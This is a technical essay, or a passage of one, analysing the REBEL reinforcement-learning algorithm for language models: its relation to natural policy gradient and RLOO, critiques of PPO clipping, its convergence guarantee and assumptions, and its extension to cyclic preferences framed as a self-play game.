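Suppose first that both responses come from π_t. Multiplying out the left-hand side gives two squared terms, ggᵀ and g'g'ᵀ, each with average F, and two cross terms such as gg'ᵀ. The responses are independent given the prompt, so the average of a cross term is the product of the averages of g and g'. Both averages are zero, by the same identity that lets REINFORCE subtract a baseline, so the left-hand side is 2Fδ. On the right, gr and g'r' each average to ∇J and the cross terms vanish for the same reason, which leaves 2η∇J. Solving for δ gives δ = ηF†∇J, which is the NPG step. Here F† is the pseudo-inverse of F, which gives the smallest solution when F has no ordinary inverse.

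Gao and colleagues' Claim 1 covers the more general case in which the second response comes from a base distribution μ. The cross terms on the left still vanish, because that requires only one of the two gradients to average to zero, and the on-policy response takes care of it. On the right, one cross term survives. It subtracts the current policy's mean reward from the reward of the response from μ. The result is

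δ = η F_mix† E_{y∼mix}[ g(y) A(x,y) ], where A(x,y) = r(x,y) − E_{π_t}[r].

Here "mix" draws half its responses from π_t and half from μ, and F_mix is the Fisher-type matrix averaged over that mixture. Gao and colleagues call this an advantage-based NPG update. But when μ is a dataset, the expression to the right of F_mix† is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. Half of it raises the log-probability of dataset responses whose reward is above the policy's average and lowers that of responses below it, even if the policy would almost never produce them. This is useful if the dataset contains better responses than the policy's own.

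### The same step with a finite batch

Claim 2 states the result for a batch of N pairs. In place of the policy gradient it has

(1/(2N)) Σ_n [ g_n (r_n − r'_n) + g'_n (r'_n − r_n) ],

so the reward of each response serves as the baseline for the other. In place of F it has (1/N) Σ_n g_n g_nᵀ, computed from the first response of each pair.

This Fisher estimate isn't the one that solves the finite problem. The normal equations for a batch contain the sample average of (g_n − g'_n)(g_n − g'_n)ᵀ. Its cross terms average to zero over infinitely many pairs, but in any particular batch they generally do not. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, which extends REBEL to conversations with several turns, restated the claim with

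F̂ = (1/(2N)) Σ_n (g_n − g'_n)(g_n − g'_n)ᵀ.

This version solves the normal equations exactly. The matrix in those equations provably has the true Fisher matrix as its expected value when both responses come from the current policy.

The correction can matter a lot in small samples. In a batch with a single pair that contains both responses of the two-response policy, the gradients differ by 0.99 − (−0.01) = 1, so the least-squares solution is δ = ηΔ. The formula in the original Claim 2 gives 0.51ηΔ if y1 comes first in the pair and 5000ηΔ if y2 comes first, although swapping them leaves REBEL's loss unchanged. The two Fisher estimates converge as the number of pairs grows, so the error doesn't affect the equivalence with NPG for unlimited data.

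Sampling limits the update whichever matrix is chosen. When π(y1) = 0.01, the chance that a pair contains both responses is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent. Every other pair contains two identical responses, so its gradients and rewards cancel and it contributes nothing. The corrected finite-batch solution is ηΔ if at least one pair contains both responses, and zero otherwise. With 35 pairs, the odds of getting at least one such pair are about even. With 512 pairs, the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 28,000.

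A problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time is just as hard to learn from with Fisher matrix preconditioning as without it. Preconditioning enlarges the rare signal from a correct answer, but it can't supply comparisons that the sampling missed. With one pair per prompt in each batch, as in REBEL's summarisation runs, the model usually has to improve on such a problem through updates from other prompts, which change the same weights.

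### The first plain gradient step is RLOO

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For k responses, Ahmadian and colleagues write its gradient estimate as

(1/k) Σ_i [ r_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j ] g_i.

With k = 2 this reduces to ½ (r − r')(g − g').

In REBEL's loss, (h/η − (r − r'))², h is again the difference between the two log-ratios. It is zero at the start of an iteration, so the gradient of the loss is

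−(2/η) (r − r')(g − g').

A gradient-descent step moves the weights along the negative gradient, which is 4/η times the RLOO estimate for the same pair. If both responses are on-policy, the two methods therefore start in the same direction.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, extend the calculation to K responses per prompt. Citing REBEL, they start from the squared loss on every pair of responses and take one gradient step from π_t. Up to a constant, the sum over pairs simplifies to Σ_i (r_i − r̄) g_i, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. Including a response's own reward in its baseline only multiplies the RLOO estimate by (K−1)/K. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, also subtracts the group's mean from each reward, but it adds clipping and usually divides by the group's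 standard deviation. The algebra holds wherever the responses came from, but the result is an unbiased policy gradient only when the samples are on-policy.

Because of the factor 4/η, raising REBEL's step size η makes the first plain gradient step smaller. The step size has its intended effect only over later steps, because it determines where the updates stop.

Expanding the square shows how:

(h/η − (r − r'))² = (r − r')² − (2/η)(r − r')h + h²/η².

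The first term is constant. The second, linear in h, gives the policy gradient, and the third penalises movement away from π_t. The third term's gradient is zero at h = 0, so the first step is pure RLOO. After that, the gradient is proportional to the residual, (r − r') − h/η, which shrinks to zero as h approaches η times the reward gap.

Suppose the gap and η are both 1 and each step removes a quarter of the remaining residual. Over four steps, h rises to 0.25, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.68. If we reused the RLOO gradient on the same pair without correction, h would rise to 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and further steps would increase it without limit.

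The difference can affect which response the trained policy favors. Yao and colleagues give an example in which REINFORCE trains on a fixed set of samples from three possible actions. The REBEL column in the table below shows the result if the starting policy has the same probabilities as the samples and training fits the pairs perfectly with η = 1.

| Action | Reward | Share of samples | Push from REINFORCE | Log-ratio after a perfect REBEL fit |
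|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.174 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.35 |

REINFORCE pushes each action by its share of the samples times its advantage over the mean reward of 0.58. Action 2 gets the largest push because it is common, and repeated steps on the same data drive its probability towards one, although action 3 is better. REBEL's first gradient step has the same bias. As training continues, the residual for action 2 shrinks and the log-ratio of action 3, which is rarer, overtakes that of action 2. Action 3 has the largest log-ratio at the minimum of the loss. If each iteration fits the regression exactly, action 3 becomes more likely than action 2 after nine iterations.

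Any benefit of REBEL's loss over two-sample RLOO must therefore come from steps after the first. For the summarisation experiments, Gao and colleagues list four passes over each batch for REBEL and PPO but give no number for RLOO. If RLOO made only one pass, comparing it with REBEL mixes the effect of the loss with that of extra training on each batch.

### Whether REBEL generalises NPG in practice

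Gao and colleagues describe REBEL as a generalisation of natural policy gradient and attribute its better performance than RLOO to preconditioning with the Fisher matrix. No training run forms this matrix, which would have about 8 × 10^18 entries for a model with 2.8 billion weights. Their implementation minimises the loss with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks.

AdamW also rescales gradients, by dividing a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. It rescales each weight separately, whereas the Fisher matrix also accounts for how changes to different weights combine. The squared gradients also include the reward gaps, so doubling every reward leaves AdamW's first step almost unchanged, while it doubles the NPG step. RLOO gets the same rescaling when trained with AdamW, so the Fisher argument can't explain a difference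 between REBEL and RLOO at the first step.

The claim is sounder when applied to the minimum of the regression, because a perfect fit is the same policy whichever optimiser finds it. If AdamW takes enough steps to get close to that minimum, the result approximates the mirror-descent update. NPG approximates the same update with a single linearised solve. In that case, REBEL can account for the curvature of the network's log-probabilities, which NPG treats as linear.

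Whether training gets close to a perfect fit depends on the settings, and in one of the chat experiments it could hardly have done so. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues set η to 1,000,000 in the first iteration, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. With η at 1,000,000, a difference of 100 between two log-ratios changes the residual by only 0.0001, so the residual hardly shrinks during training unless the reward gaps are that small. Fitting a reward gap of 0.1 perfectly would require a log-ratio difference of 100,000.

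In that first iteration the squared loss was therefore almost linear, and its gradient remained a policy gradient on old samples throughout the pass over the dataset. The pairs were the best and worst of five responses, so this isn't exactly RLOO. The optimiser's learning rate and the length of the pass limited how far the model moved, and the regression target contributed little to that limit. By the third iteration, a log-ratio difference of 100 would change the residual by 1, which is enough to matter. The summarisation runs used η = 1, where the regression limits the model's movement far more strongly.

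Related algorithms have the same gap between theory and practice. In *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS*, Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied relative entropy policy search, a method from robotics that researchers had used for a decade without any guarantee for stochastic, gradient-based solvers. They proved convergence rates for such solvers, provided the algorithm can draw extra samples from the environment. REBEL's theorem instead assumes that the regression error is small and does not specify how the optimiser achieves this.

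### The case against clipping, and a reply

NPG requires too much computation for large networks, and so does its successor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which maximises an estimate of the reward while limiting the KL divergence from the old policy. The limit is meant to keep the new policy within a *trust region*, the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the estimate is reliable. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), PPO introduced clipping to approximate this limit with less computation.

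Gao and colleagues argue that clipping is a poor substitute for a KL penalty because it fails to keep the new policy near the old one and applies the same range to every action. With ε = 0.2, the gradient that raises a good action's probability becomes zero once that probability has risen by 20 per cent, whether the action's advantage is 0.1 or 3. A KL penalty allows a large change to one response if the others change little, and REBEL's target is proportional to the reward gap. Clipping also wastes the samples whose gradients it sets to zero.

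PPO for language models usually clips each token separately, so the probability of the whole response can still change a lot. If every token in a 53-token summary becomes 1.2 times as likely, no token crosses the clipping limit, but the summary becomes about 16,000 times as likely.

Later work supports much of this criticism. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) likewise finds that ratio clipping does not explicitly enforce a trust region. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the quantity that PPO checks. The total variation distance between two policies, a standard measure of how much probability has moved, is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all tokens, where ρ is the ratio of new to old probability. PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the sampled token.

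A single token's probability ratio can be a badly misleading measure of how much the policy has changed. In Qi and colleagues' example, a rare token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. A common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 0.19 of the probability, but the ratio of 0.808 is within the clipping range for ε = 0.2, so clipping does nothing. Clipping therefore slows learning about rare tokens and allows large shifts in common ones.

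Qi and colleagues still want a trust region because training systems reuse samples for several updates to save time, and because the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights. Their algorithm keeps PPO's structure but uses an estimate of the divergence to decide when to block an update. It trained more stably than GRPO and reached better final results.

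Yao and colleagues offer the most direct defence of clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems while controlling how out of date the samples were. Plain REINFORCE collapsed in off-policy settings, whereas versions with clipping kept learning. Removing the probability ratio from the gradient while keeping the clipping rule made almost no difference, so the benefit came from clipping. The usual clipping range was tighter than necessary, since letting the ratio fall by up to 60 per cent or rise by up to 200 per cent sped up training without loss of stability, except when all the data came from the initial model.

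This fits with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping rarely took effect in their runs and that removing it did no harm. Their policy changed slowly between batches, so the samples were nearly on-policy and clipping was rarely needed. Some limit on policy updates becomes important when training reuses samples heavily or receives them late.

In REBEL, the h²/η² term provides that restraint. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design, SPO, which replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty so that the gradient doesn't vanish outside the allowed range. A quadratic term can pull a sampled pair back after it overshoots, whereas clipping only stops pushing it further. But like clipping, the quadratic term acts only on the responses in the batch, and a small loss on those pairs doesn't bound the KL divergence over all the other responses.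 The restraint also weakens with the square of the step size η, so very little remains at η = 1,000,000.

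## What the convergence guarantee says and what it assumes

If every regression fits perfectly, REBEL is mirror descent, and its gap to any comparison policy shrinks like 1/T. Networks don't fit perfectly, so Gao and colleagues also prove a result that tolerates errors, as long as these are small on average over the responses that training samples. Let π* be any policy to compare against. It need not be optimal, and the network need not be able to represent it. With a suitable step size, their Theorem 1 gives

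(1/T) Σ_t ( E_{π*}[r] − E_{π_t}[r] ) ≤ 2A √( ln|Y| / T ) + √( 10Cε ).

The sum runs over the policies π_0 to π_{T−1}, and the symbols are:

- |Y|, the number of possible responses.
- A, the largest absolute value of the fitted advantage A_t, defined below, over all prompts, responses and iterations.
- ε, the regression error: an upper limit, at every iteration, on REBEL's mean squared loss over fresh pairs, with one response from π_t and the other from the base distribution μ.
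- C, the concentrability coefficient: the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

The *optimisation term*, 2A√(ln|Y|/T), falls as training goes on. The *coverage term*, √(10Cε), doesn't depend on T, so more iterations can't remove it.

### The proof

Recall the residual Δ(x,y) = (1/η) ln( π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − r(x,y). Averaged over prompts, the expected loss on a pair of independent responses splits, as before, into three parts:

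Var_{π_t}(Δ) + Var_μ(Δ) + ( E_{π_t}[Δ] − E_μ[Δ] )².

None of the three parts can be negative and they add up to at most ε, so each is at most ε.

Rearranging the definition of Δ gives π_{t+1} = π_t exp( η(r + Δ) ). This holds however bad the fit is, because Δ absorbs whatever the regression got wrong. Subtracting the mean under π_t changes only the normalising constant, so

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(ηA_t), where A_t = r + Δ − E_{π_t}[r + Δ].

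An imperfect REBEL iteration is therefore an exact mirror-descent step on a slightly wrong reward. Taking logarithms and averaging over π* gives

η E_{π*}[A_t] = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) + ln Z_t, where Z_t = E_{π_t}[ exp(ηA_t) ].

If ηA ≤ 1, the inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² applies. Since A_t averages to zero under π_t, ln Z_t is at most η²A². In the sum over iterations, neighbouring KL terms cancel and only the starting one matters:

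(1/T) Σ_t E_{π*}[A_t] ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_0) / (ηT) + ηA².

For a uniform π_0, the KL is at most ln|Y|. Setting η = √(ln|Y|/T)/A makes the two parts equal, and their sum is the optimisation term.

The last step replaces A_t with the true advantage, whose average under π* is the gap in reward. The two differ by Δ − E_{π_t}[Δ]. Training limits this difference on responses from μ, but bounding the gap requires a limit on responses from π*. No response is more than C times as likely under π* as under μ, so the mean square of the difference is at most C times as large under π* as under μ. Gao and colleagues bound the mean square under μ by 10ε, so it is at most 10Cε under π*. The square root of 10Cε is the coverage term.

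The factor of 10 comes from using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² twice, which is unnecessary. Under μ, the mean of (Δ − E_{π_t}[Δ])² is exactly Var_μ(Δ) + ( E_{π_t}[Δ] − E_μ[Δ] )². These two terms are two of the three parts of the loss, so their sum is at most ε. The coverage term can therefore be reduced to √(Cε), about a third of the published value.

### Why one response should come from the current policy

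The quantity that must be small contains E_{π_t}[Δ], the average residual on the current policy's own responses. If both responses came from a fixed dataset, the loss would measure only the residual's variance within that dataset. The policy could then fit the dataset perfectly while drifting on responses outside it, as in the earlier example where training saw only responses A and B and most of the probability moved to C.

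Gao and colleagues contrast this with Q-NPG, a version of the natural policy gradient, analysed in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), that fits a linear function to the long-run reward of each action. They say its sample complexity grows polynomially with the number of actions because it picks actions uniformly at random to cover both π_t and π*. With text, uniform sampling could make C as large as |Y|. REBEL can return to the same prompt and draw one response from π_t and another from μ, so each distribution needs to cover only one policy.

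An off-policy distribution ν_t can replace π_t, but this adds a factor of max π_t/ν_t to the bound. Gao and colleagues made this substitution in the Llama-3 chat runs, which paired the best of five samples with the worst, and they state that the worst-of-five distribution still covers π_t. It hardly does in the formal sense, because a response at the 90th percentile of reward is about 2,000 times less likely to be the worst of five than to be a single draw, and at the 99th percentile the factor is 20 million. The best and worst of one group of five also aren't independent, so the three-part split above no longer holds exactly. Theorem 1 therefore offers little support for this recipe, though it may work well in practice.

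### Putting in numbers

For the 53-token summaries, ln|Y| is 573, so with A = 1 and T = 1,000 the optimisation term is about 1.5. If the fitted advantages are accurate, the gap can't exceed A = 1, so the bound is uninformative at T = 1,000. The optimisation term drops below 1 after about 2,300 iterations and reaches 0.1 after about 229,000. The condition ηA ≤ 1 also requires T to be at least 573, but one pass over the 117,000 summarisation prompts in batches of 512 takes about 230 iterations.

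These figures assume a uniform initial policy π_0, which no one uses. The proof needs only KL(π* ‖ π_0), which was 46 in the earlier example of a pretrained model that gives the best response a probability of 10^−20. With that value, the optimisation term is 0.43 after 1,000 iterations.

Starting from a pretrained model helps the coverage term much less than the KL term. With μ = π_0, the KL is at most ln C, while the coverage term grows with the square root of C. For the policy that always writes the best summary, C is 10^20, and the coverage term stays above 0.1 unless ε is below 10^−23. C can also be large for a less extreme comparison policy. If μ gives each token half the probability that π* does, C over 53 tokens is 2^53, or 9 × 10^15. If μ gives each token 90 per cent of its probability under π*, C is only 266. But small differences per token compound over long texts, and at 99 per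 cent per token, C reaches about 23,000 over 1,000 tokens.

C and the KL don't always grow with the length of a response. Suppose a task has right and wrong answers, the initial model solves it 5 per cent of the time, and π* is the initial model restricted to its correct answers. Every correct answer is then 20 times as likely under π*, so C = 20 and the KL is 3.0, whether the solutions have ten tokens or ten thousand. After 1,000 iterations the optimisation term is 0.11 for A = 1. The coverage term is 0.1 when ε is 0.00005. A policy that never changed would have an error of 0.095, the mean squared reward gap between two samples, so the regression has to remove 99.95 per cent of that error to reach this ε (99.5 per cent with the tighter constant). C is a maximum over prompts, so the hardest problem in the training set determines it.

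### The remaining premises

ε refers to new prompts and new responses, and a low training loss on 512 pairs doesn't establish it. Gao and colleagues expect ε to be small because transformers are flexible enough to fit reward differences. That is a reasonable view of what a network could represent, but it leaves open what four passes over a small batch will teach it. In the first iteration of the Llama-3 chat runs, where η was so large that the residuals hardly shrank, ε stayed close to the full mean squared reward gap, and the bound was empty.

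The limit on A is stricter than it looks because it applies to every possible response, including those that training never samples. A_t equals the log-ratio minus its mean under π_t, all divided by η, so the condition ηA ≤ 1 means that no response's log-ratio may differ from the mean by more than 1 in one iteration. A bound on the average error, such as ε, can't ensure this. The proof still holds when rare responses become much less likely, because e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² for all negative z, but it fails when unsampled responses become much more likely, which likelihood displacement can cause.

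Theorem 1 also bounds the average performance of the policies, so at least one of them must do as well as the bound, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. If every regression were perfect, no step could lower the expected reward, and the last policy would be the best. Regression errors can make the last policy worse than earlier ones. Practitioners can score saved checkpoints on held-out prompts and keep the best, which takes little extra work when the reward comes from a program or a reward model.

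### How many samples the linear case needs

We need a model of the regression to relate ε to the number of samples. Gao and colleagues use *log-linear* policies, π(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,y)), for which REBEL's problem is linear regression. If the reward is also linear in the d features φ, ε is typically of order d/|D_t|, where |D_t| is the number of pairs in the batch.

To keep each term of the bound at or below α, we need about 10Cd/α² pairs per iteration for the coverage term, assuming the unstated constant in front of d/|D_t| is one, and 4A² KL(π* ‖ π_0)/α² iterations for the optimisation term. Every iteration draws new pairs, so the total is proportional to 1/α⁴, and halving α multiplies it by 16. For the problem with C = 20 and a KL of 3, with d = 1,000, A = 1 and α = 0.1, this comes to 20 million pairs in each of 1,200 iterations. REBEL's summarisation runs used 512 pairs per batch. We can't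 use a worst-case bound to predict how many pairs training needs, or to explain why 512 are enough.

The rate compares well with earlier theory. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* trains Q-NPG with N steps of stochastic gradient ascent per iteration, and its error falls as 1/N^{1/4}. Halving that error takes 16 times as many steps, whereas the d/|D_t| rate needs only four times as many pairs.

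A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its rewards have no noise. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the linear case, a finite number of noiseless reward differences determines the weights exactly, with no need to iterate. The d/|D_t| rate describes noisy rewards, such as single human ratings. With a reward model, ε stays above zero mostly because the network hasn't been trained on enough data to generalise, or because no setting of its weights fits the rewards.

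### Policy completeness

The regression has to succeed at every iteration, whatever policy π_t training has reached. So for every policy π the network can represent, it must also be able to represent something close to the improved policy π exp(ηr)/Z. This property is called *policy completeness*. It is stronger than *realizability*, which requires only that the network can represent the single policy we want to learn.

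In their paper on REFUEL, the multi-turn extension of REBEL, Gao and colleagues define an approximate form of completeness. For a single turn, it requires that for every π in the class there is a π' in the class, and some function c(x) of the prompt alone, with

E_{x, y∼π} [ ( (1/η) ln( π'(y|x) / π(y|x) ) − r(x,y) + c(x) )² ] ≤ ε_Π.

Here c(x) is an intercept that depends only on the prompt x, so it cancels when the two responses in a pair are compared. The algorithm never learns c(x), which can therefore be arbitrarily complicated without affecting the pair loss. When both responses are sampled on-policy, the best π' has an expected pair loss of at most 2ε_Π.

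For log-linear policies, the condition reduces to approximating r(x,y) by w·φ(x,y) + g(x), where g can be any function. Earlier analyses of NPG required w·φ(x,y) alone to approximate the reward (in general, the long-run reward). Proposition 1 in the REFUEL paper shows that whenever this older condition holds with error ε, the new one holds with ε_Π ≤ ε. The converse fails, since Proposition 2 gives a case where ε_Π is zero and the older condition has an error of 1.

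These values arise with two equally common prompts, one easy and one hard, each with two equally likely responses whose single feature is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The rewards are 2 and 0 on the easy prompt, and 0 and −2 on the hard one. The feature predicts the reward gap within each prompt perfectly, but no multiple of it can capture the easy prompt's higher rewards overall, so the best linear fit has a mean squared error of exactly 1. Setting g to 1 on the easy prompt and −1 on the hard one reduces the error to zero.

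Gao and colleagues argue that subtracting the policy's mean reward and fitting the resulting advantages fixes g(x) at one particular value, whereas pairing leaves it free. For example, if two equally likely responses have rewards 1 and 0 and features 1 and 0, their advantages are ½ and −½, but no multiple of a zero feature equals −½.

However, these comparisons all concern regressions on the raw features φ. The natural gradient fits advantages by least squares, using the gradients of the log-probability as features. For a log-linear policy, that gradient is φ minus its mean under the policy. If we choose the best g(x) for a given w, the remaining error is A − w·(φ − E_π[φ]), where A here is the true advantage. This is the same as the natural gradient's error. So the propositions distinguish pairwise regression from Q-NPG but not from the natural gradient, as expected, because pairwise regression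 and the natural gradient produce the same step for log-linear policies.

Completeness is also a weaker assumption with one turn than with several. With several turns, the long-run value of a reply depends on how the policy continues the conversation, so the regression target changes with the policy, whereas the reward for a single response is fixed. If a log-linear class contains both π_0 and a policy proportional to π_0 exp(r/β), then r must be linear in the features up to a function of the prompt, and completeness follows (apart from any limit on the size of θ). This argument relies on the log-linear form, so it does not apply to transformers.

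Fixing the regression target removes the need for completeness. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) fit the policy's log-ratio to the initial model at every step, so the solution is the same each time and their guarantee needs only realizability. For log-linear policies, one term in the general rate falls only as T^{−1/8}, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. With plain gradient descent and the added assumption that the Fisher matrix keeps full rank, they prove a rate of T^{−1/2} for the final policy, not just for an average.

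### Sharper results for KL-regularised problems

Theorem 1 measures policies by reward alone. Most theory from 2025 and 2026 instead scores a policy by its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the initial model π_0, with β fixed. The best policy by this score is proportional to π_0 exp(r/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy makes no response more than e^{1/β} times as likely as it was under π_0, however long the response is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) identifies this bounded ratio as the key to its results.

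Those results concern *regret*, the total shortfall in score over T rounds of learning. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that regret can grow as slowly as ln T, so the average shortfall per round is roughly 1/T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* achieved this without a bonus for exploring uncertain responses, by sampling from the policy that the current reward estimate implies. The gain over a 1/√T rate comes from the shape of the objective. A smooth function is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the estimated reward causes a shortfall proportional to the square of the error. In REBEL's bound, the shortfall is proportional to the error itself, √ε.

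Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed a further obstacle. Earlier bounds depended on the *eluder dimension*, a measure of how long a learner can keep meeting cases that its past data doesn't settle, which can be very large for flexible models. Their regret bound for greedy sampling is of order

(1/β) e^{2/β} ln T × ln(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. The exponential factor replaces the eluder dimension, and its size depends entirely on β:

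| β | Largest possible C with μ = π_0, e^{1/β} | Factor in the regret bound, e^{2/β} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

REBEL's summarisation runs used a penalty of 0.05, and reward-model scores can span a wider range than 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong regularisation, but explicit exploration has the better one as β shrinks.

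Some exponential dependence seems unavoidable. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines coverage as the largest ratio between the regularised optimum and the initial model. It cites a proof that online DPO, which samples both responses from its current policy, needs at least on the order of min( coverage, e^{R/β} ) reward queries in the worst case, where R is the maximum reward. An exploration bonus can reduce this to about d²/α² queries for log-linear policies. But the paper also proves that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model must draw at least min( coverage, e^{R/β} ) samples, even if it uses few reward queries. REBEL has no exploration bonus, so the coefficient C in its bound reflects a real difficulty, not just a weakness of the proof. The limit is milder in the right-or-wrong task, where Brantley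 and colleagues assume that the initial model solves every problem with some minimum probability. If that probability is 5 per cent, the coverage is at most 20.

None of the logarithmic bounds applies to REBEL as it stands. Wang and colleagues' algorithm refits its reward estimate to all past data and samples from the exact policy this implies, whereas REBEL fits a network to the latest batch. Theorem 1 itself does extend to the regularised score, though Gao and colleagues don't state this. With the penalty inside the reward, r_t = RM − γ ln(π_t/π_0), a short calculation gives

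E_{π*}[r_t] − E_{π_t}[r_t] = J(π*) − J(π_t) + γ KL(π* ‖ π_t), where J(π) = E_π[RM] − γ KL(π ‖ π_0).

The proof bounds the average of the left-hand side even when the reward changes between iterations. The last term on the right is never negative, so the same bound holds for the gap in J, provided A and ε refer to the penalised reward.

Theorem 1 treats C as a constant, but when μ is the current policy, coverage improves as the policy does. Suppose one response starts with a probability of 10^−20 and its reward is 1 higher than every other response's. Under exact steps with η = 1, C for a policy that always chooses this response falls by a factor of about e per iteration and reaches about 2 after 46 iterations. This assumes that the regression is accurate even for a response that the policy almost never samples at first. Kim and colleagues, who come closest to analysing REBEL's own regression,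 prove that such improvement can sustain itself. Once the batch is larger than a threshold set by the initial coverage, the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, down to a floor proportional to 1/n for batches of n pairs, or to the reward model's own error if that is larger. Coverage then no longer multiplies the final error.

Their theorem covers REBEL's squared loss only when the target is fixed, either by measuring log-ratios from π_0 or by subtracting a multiple of ln(π_t/π_0) from the reward. They consider the original moving-anchor update flawed because repeated steps concentrate all the probability on the highest-reward response. That outcome is a success by the standard of Theorem 1, which concerns only reward. To test the criticism, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five iterations and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with a correction for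 response length. REBEL rose from 40.8 per cent after one iteration to 43.8 after three, then slipped to 42.9 after five. With the subtraction, the win rate kept rising, from 39.0 to 44.1. REBEL's decline is less than a point, and overfitting to the reward model would produce the same pattern. Gao and colleagues had already used the same subtraction as their KL penalty for summarisation, but had set it to zero for the Llama-3 chat runs.

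## Extending the regression to cyclic preferences

REBEL needs a reward for every response, but people usually supply comparisons. A reward model can reproduce those comparisons only if they fit some ranking. Suppose raters prefer response a to b, b to c, and c to a. A reward that agreed with all three judgements would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible.

Majority preferences can be cyclic even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank the responses abc, bca and cab, from best to worst. The first and third prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this a *Condorcet cycle*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference are a difference in rewards, so they must sum to zero around any cycle. Here each of the three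 is ln 2, so they sum to about 2.08.

Gao and colleagues point out that one person can also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different features. The person might choose between a and b on accuracy, between b and c on clarity, and between c and a on brevity. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds test data this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. It selects three responses to a prompt so that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on a different quality.

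### Preferences as a game

To handle such cases, Gao and colleagues replace the reward with a *preference function*,

l(x,y,y') = 2P(y preferred to y') − 1.

The value of l(y,y') runs from −1, when y always loses to y', to 1, when y always wins. Swapping the responses changes the sign, and a response compared with itself scores 0. For the three voters above, l(a,b) is 1/3. For two policies, l(π,π') is the average of l(y,y') over prompts and responses, with y drawn from π and y' from π'.

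When every response loses to some other response, no single response is best, but we can still look for a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats on average. If a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins, the minimax winner picks each a third of the time, and any opponent wins as often as it loses. If the margins are unequal, it picks each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, if l(a,b) = 0.2, l(b,c) = 0.4 and l(c,a) = 0.6, it picks a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

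Social choice theorists have studied the minimax winner since the 1960s under the name *maximal lottery*. It always exists, and if one response beats every other, it puts all its probability on that response. When a reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that reward.

The *duality gap* measures how far a policy π is from being a minimax winner:

DG(π) = max over π' of l(π',π) − min over π' of l(π,π').

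The two parts of the duality gap are equal because swapping the policies only changes the sign of the margin, so the gap is twice the strongest opponent's margin and ranges from 0 to 2. If every win in a cycle is certain and a policy picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the strongest opponent always answers c, which beats a and loses to b. Its margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, or a 60 per cent win rate, so the duality gap is 0.4.

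### Training a policy against itself

The standard way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other. This requires keeping two large models in memory, and adversarial training of neural networks is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one policy is enough. If two copies of a policy start identical and follow the same update rule, the symmetry of the game gives them the same rewards, so they make the same update and remain identical.

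The policy plays against itself, and the reward for a response is its average preference over the policy's own responses:

r_t(x,y) = E_{y''∼π_t} [ l(x,y,y'') ] = l(x,y,π_t).

In practice, this means sampling several responses to a prompt, comparing them with a preference model, and rewarding each according to its win rate. The reward changes at every iteration because the opponent changes. The mean reward under π_t is always zero, since a policy ties with itself on average.

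Unlike the output of an ordinary reward model, this reward can't exceed 1, which is useful even when the preferences are transitive. A response that the judge greatly overrates gains no more than one that wins every comparison.

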